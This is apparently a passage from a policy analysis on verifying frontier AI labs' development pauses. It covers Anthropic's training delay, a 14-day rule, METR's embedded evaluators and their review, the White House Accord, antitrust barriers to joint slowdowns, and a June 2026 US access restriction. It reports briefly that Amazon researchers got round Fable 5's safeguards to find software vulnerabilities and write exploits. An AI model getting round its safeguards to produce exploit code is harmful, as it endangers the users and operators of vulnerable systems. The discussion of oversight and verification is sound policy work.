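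The strongest public evidence for the delay is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share listing. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the risk section that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The company also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of Amodei's essay, accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

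The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei wrote about it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic presented the delay first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership. That description is fair, but a delay can be both costly and good publicity.

The blog's more serious criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins, so both dates used to measure the delay come from Anthropic. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose plans had been too optimistic, could claim it had delayed out of caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. For its next model, it could remove the doubt by giving METR the schedule in advance and letting METR report whether the start had moved, without publishing either date.

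The stock market doesn't help settle whether the cost was real. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, whether or not investors were worried.

### The 14-day rule

Under the rule it announced with the delay, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require.

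The company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The second judgement is especially difficult because research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish that log.

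The rule probably has little effect even if Anthropic follows it strictly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If the rule had covered all three, researchers working on capabilities would have spent a total of six weeks without the newest model. But they could have kept using the previous one, which in two cases would have been at most a few months old.

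### Embedded evaluators, promised and matched

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one AI company promising to match a rival's commitment.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its commitment within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly question a redaction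 without revealing the redacted material.

The right to publish was a sticking point. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

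Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This rule protects secrets and reduces one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it. The team also has only six members, and Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people may well be too few to assess everything Anthropic does, but they could probably tell whether a large training run has started if they can see the schedule and how the company is using its chips.

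It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its pledge. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's embedded evaluators as a promise. OpenAI had by then let METR and Redwood investigate particular problems, which is valuable but does not give evaluators a permanent place inside the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI had admitted anyone on similar terms by early December. Press reports of the pledge mention no deadline, so it is also hard to say whether OpenAI is late.

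On 30 November OpenAI made a broader commitment, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's post included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A rival could make the same promise immediately, and nobody could check whether either company was keeping it.

### What METR could and could not see

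METR published a separate review of Anthropic on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training and compute data, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

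METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that number very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said they were up to 12 times as productive with the newest model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

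Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR, which had inside access, got 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores because it could include unreleased models. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide the methods, but because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's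 judgement.

The review was not designed to verify a pause, and its main figure would hardly change if a company paused. Even a complete stop for three weeks would reduce a year's progress by only about 6%, which is small compared with the width of METR's confidence interval for the index, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. At the doubled pace, a company could stop all research for six weeks, the length of the delay, and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress that year as it used to.

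Outsiders with this kind of access can at least dispute a company's view of whether it has crossed its own limits. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

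### The White House Accord

The government's main attempt to let outsiders inspect the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

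On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

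The dates make compliance easier to judge, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The board review is a weaker promise because a company need only aim to hold the meeting in January, so one that holds it in March has arguably done what it said. None of the milestones limits training or requires a company to disclose a pause. The auditors could help verify a pause if their contracts let them examine training schedules and publish what they find, but the milestones leave both points open.

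### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic would need an agreement to turn their separate pauses into a reciprocal suspension. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight says courts might treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, like one between oil companies to pump less.

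Courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They treat price fixing and naked restrictions on output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge restraints that form part of a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks the choice between the two would decide the case, and that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as illegal in itself.

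A society of professional engineers banned competitive bidding, saying that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI company would be able to point to a more dramatic danger, but its argument would have much the same form.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers say the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that it makes paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit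 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They will have to prove an agreement, because companies that make similar decisions independently don't violate Section 1. Public praise for an essay seems like weak evidence of an agreement, and METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up makes it harder to argue that subscribers have already lost anything. The case was still at an early stage in November, when the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

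Antitrust law therefore favours unilateral pauses, which are the least useful to a rival. A company can stop alone without much antitrust risk, but no other company then has to stop, and the one that paused can restart unannounced. If Alder and Birch exchange promises to pause, that exchange is the agreement a plaintiff would need to prove. Sending inspectors into each other's data centres could add to the risk, because antitrust authorities are suspicious of competitors who share their plans. Independent evaluators are safer, and Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone.

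Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in September and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies could start work without an antitrust exemption or a new law. Both may be right, since OpenAI can admit evaluators now but would take a much larger legal risk by agreeing with Anthropic to cap training compute. Existing law protects some joint research ventures, but Holland & Knight thinks that protection is only partial. The companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other if Congress required every frontier developer to wait.

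### The access restriction of June 2026

The US government has already stopped one company's models in a way that everyone could see. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off both models for everyone.

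Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction, 18 days after it began.

Lutnick's letter lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic announced more specific steps the same day, including government access to frontier models before release and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre checked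 the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

This comes closer to a reciprocal suspension than any of the companies' own pauses, because each side gave something in return for the other's step. It also has a form of snapback, since Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access to its own models, and its customers might not find out until the models went offline. The specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it is keeping them.
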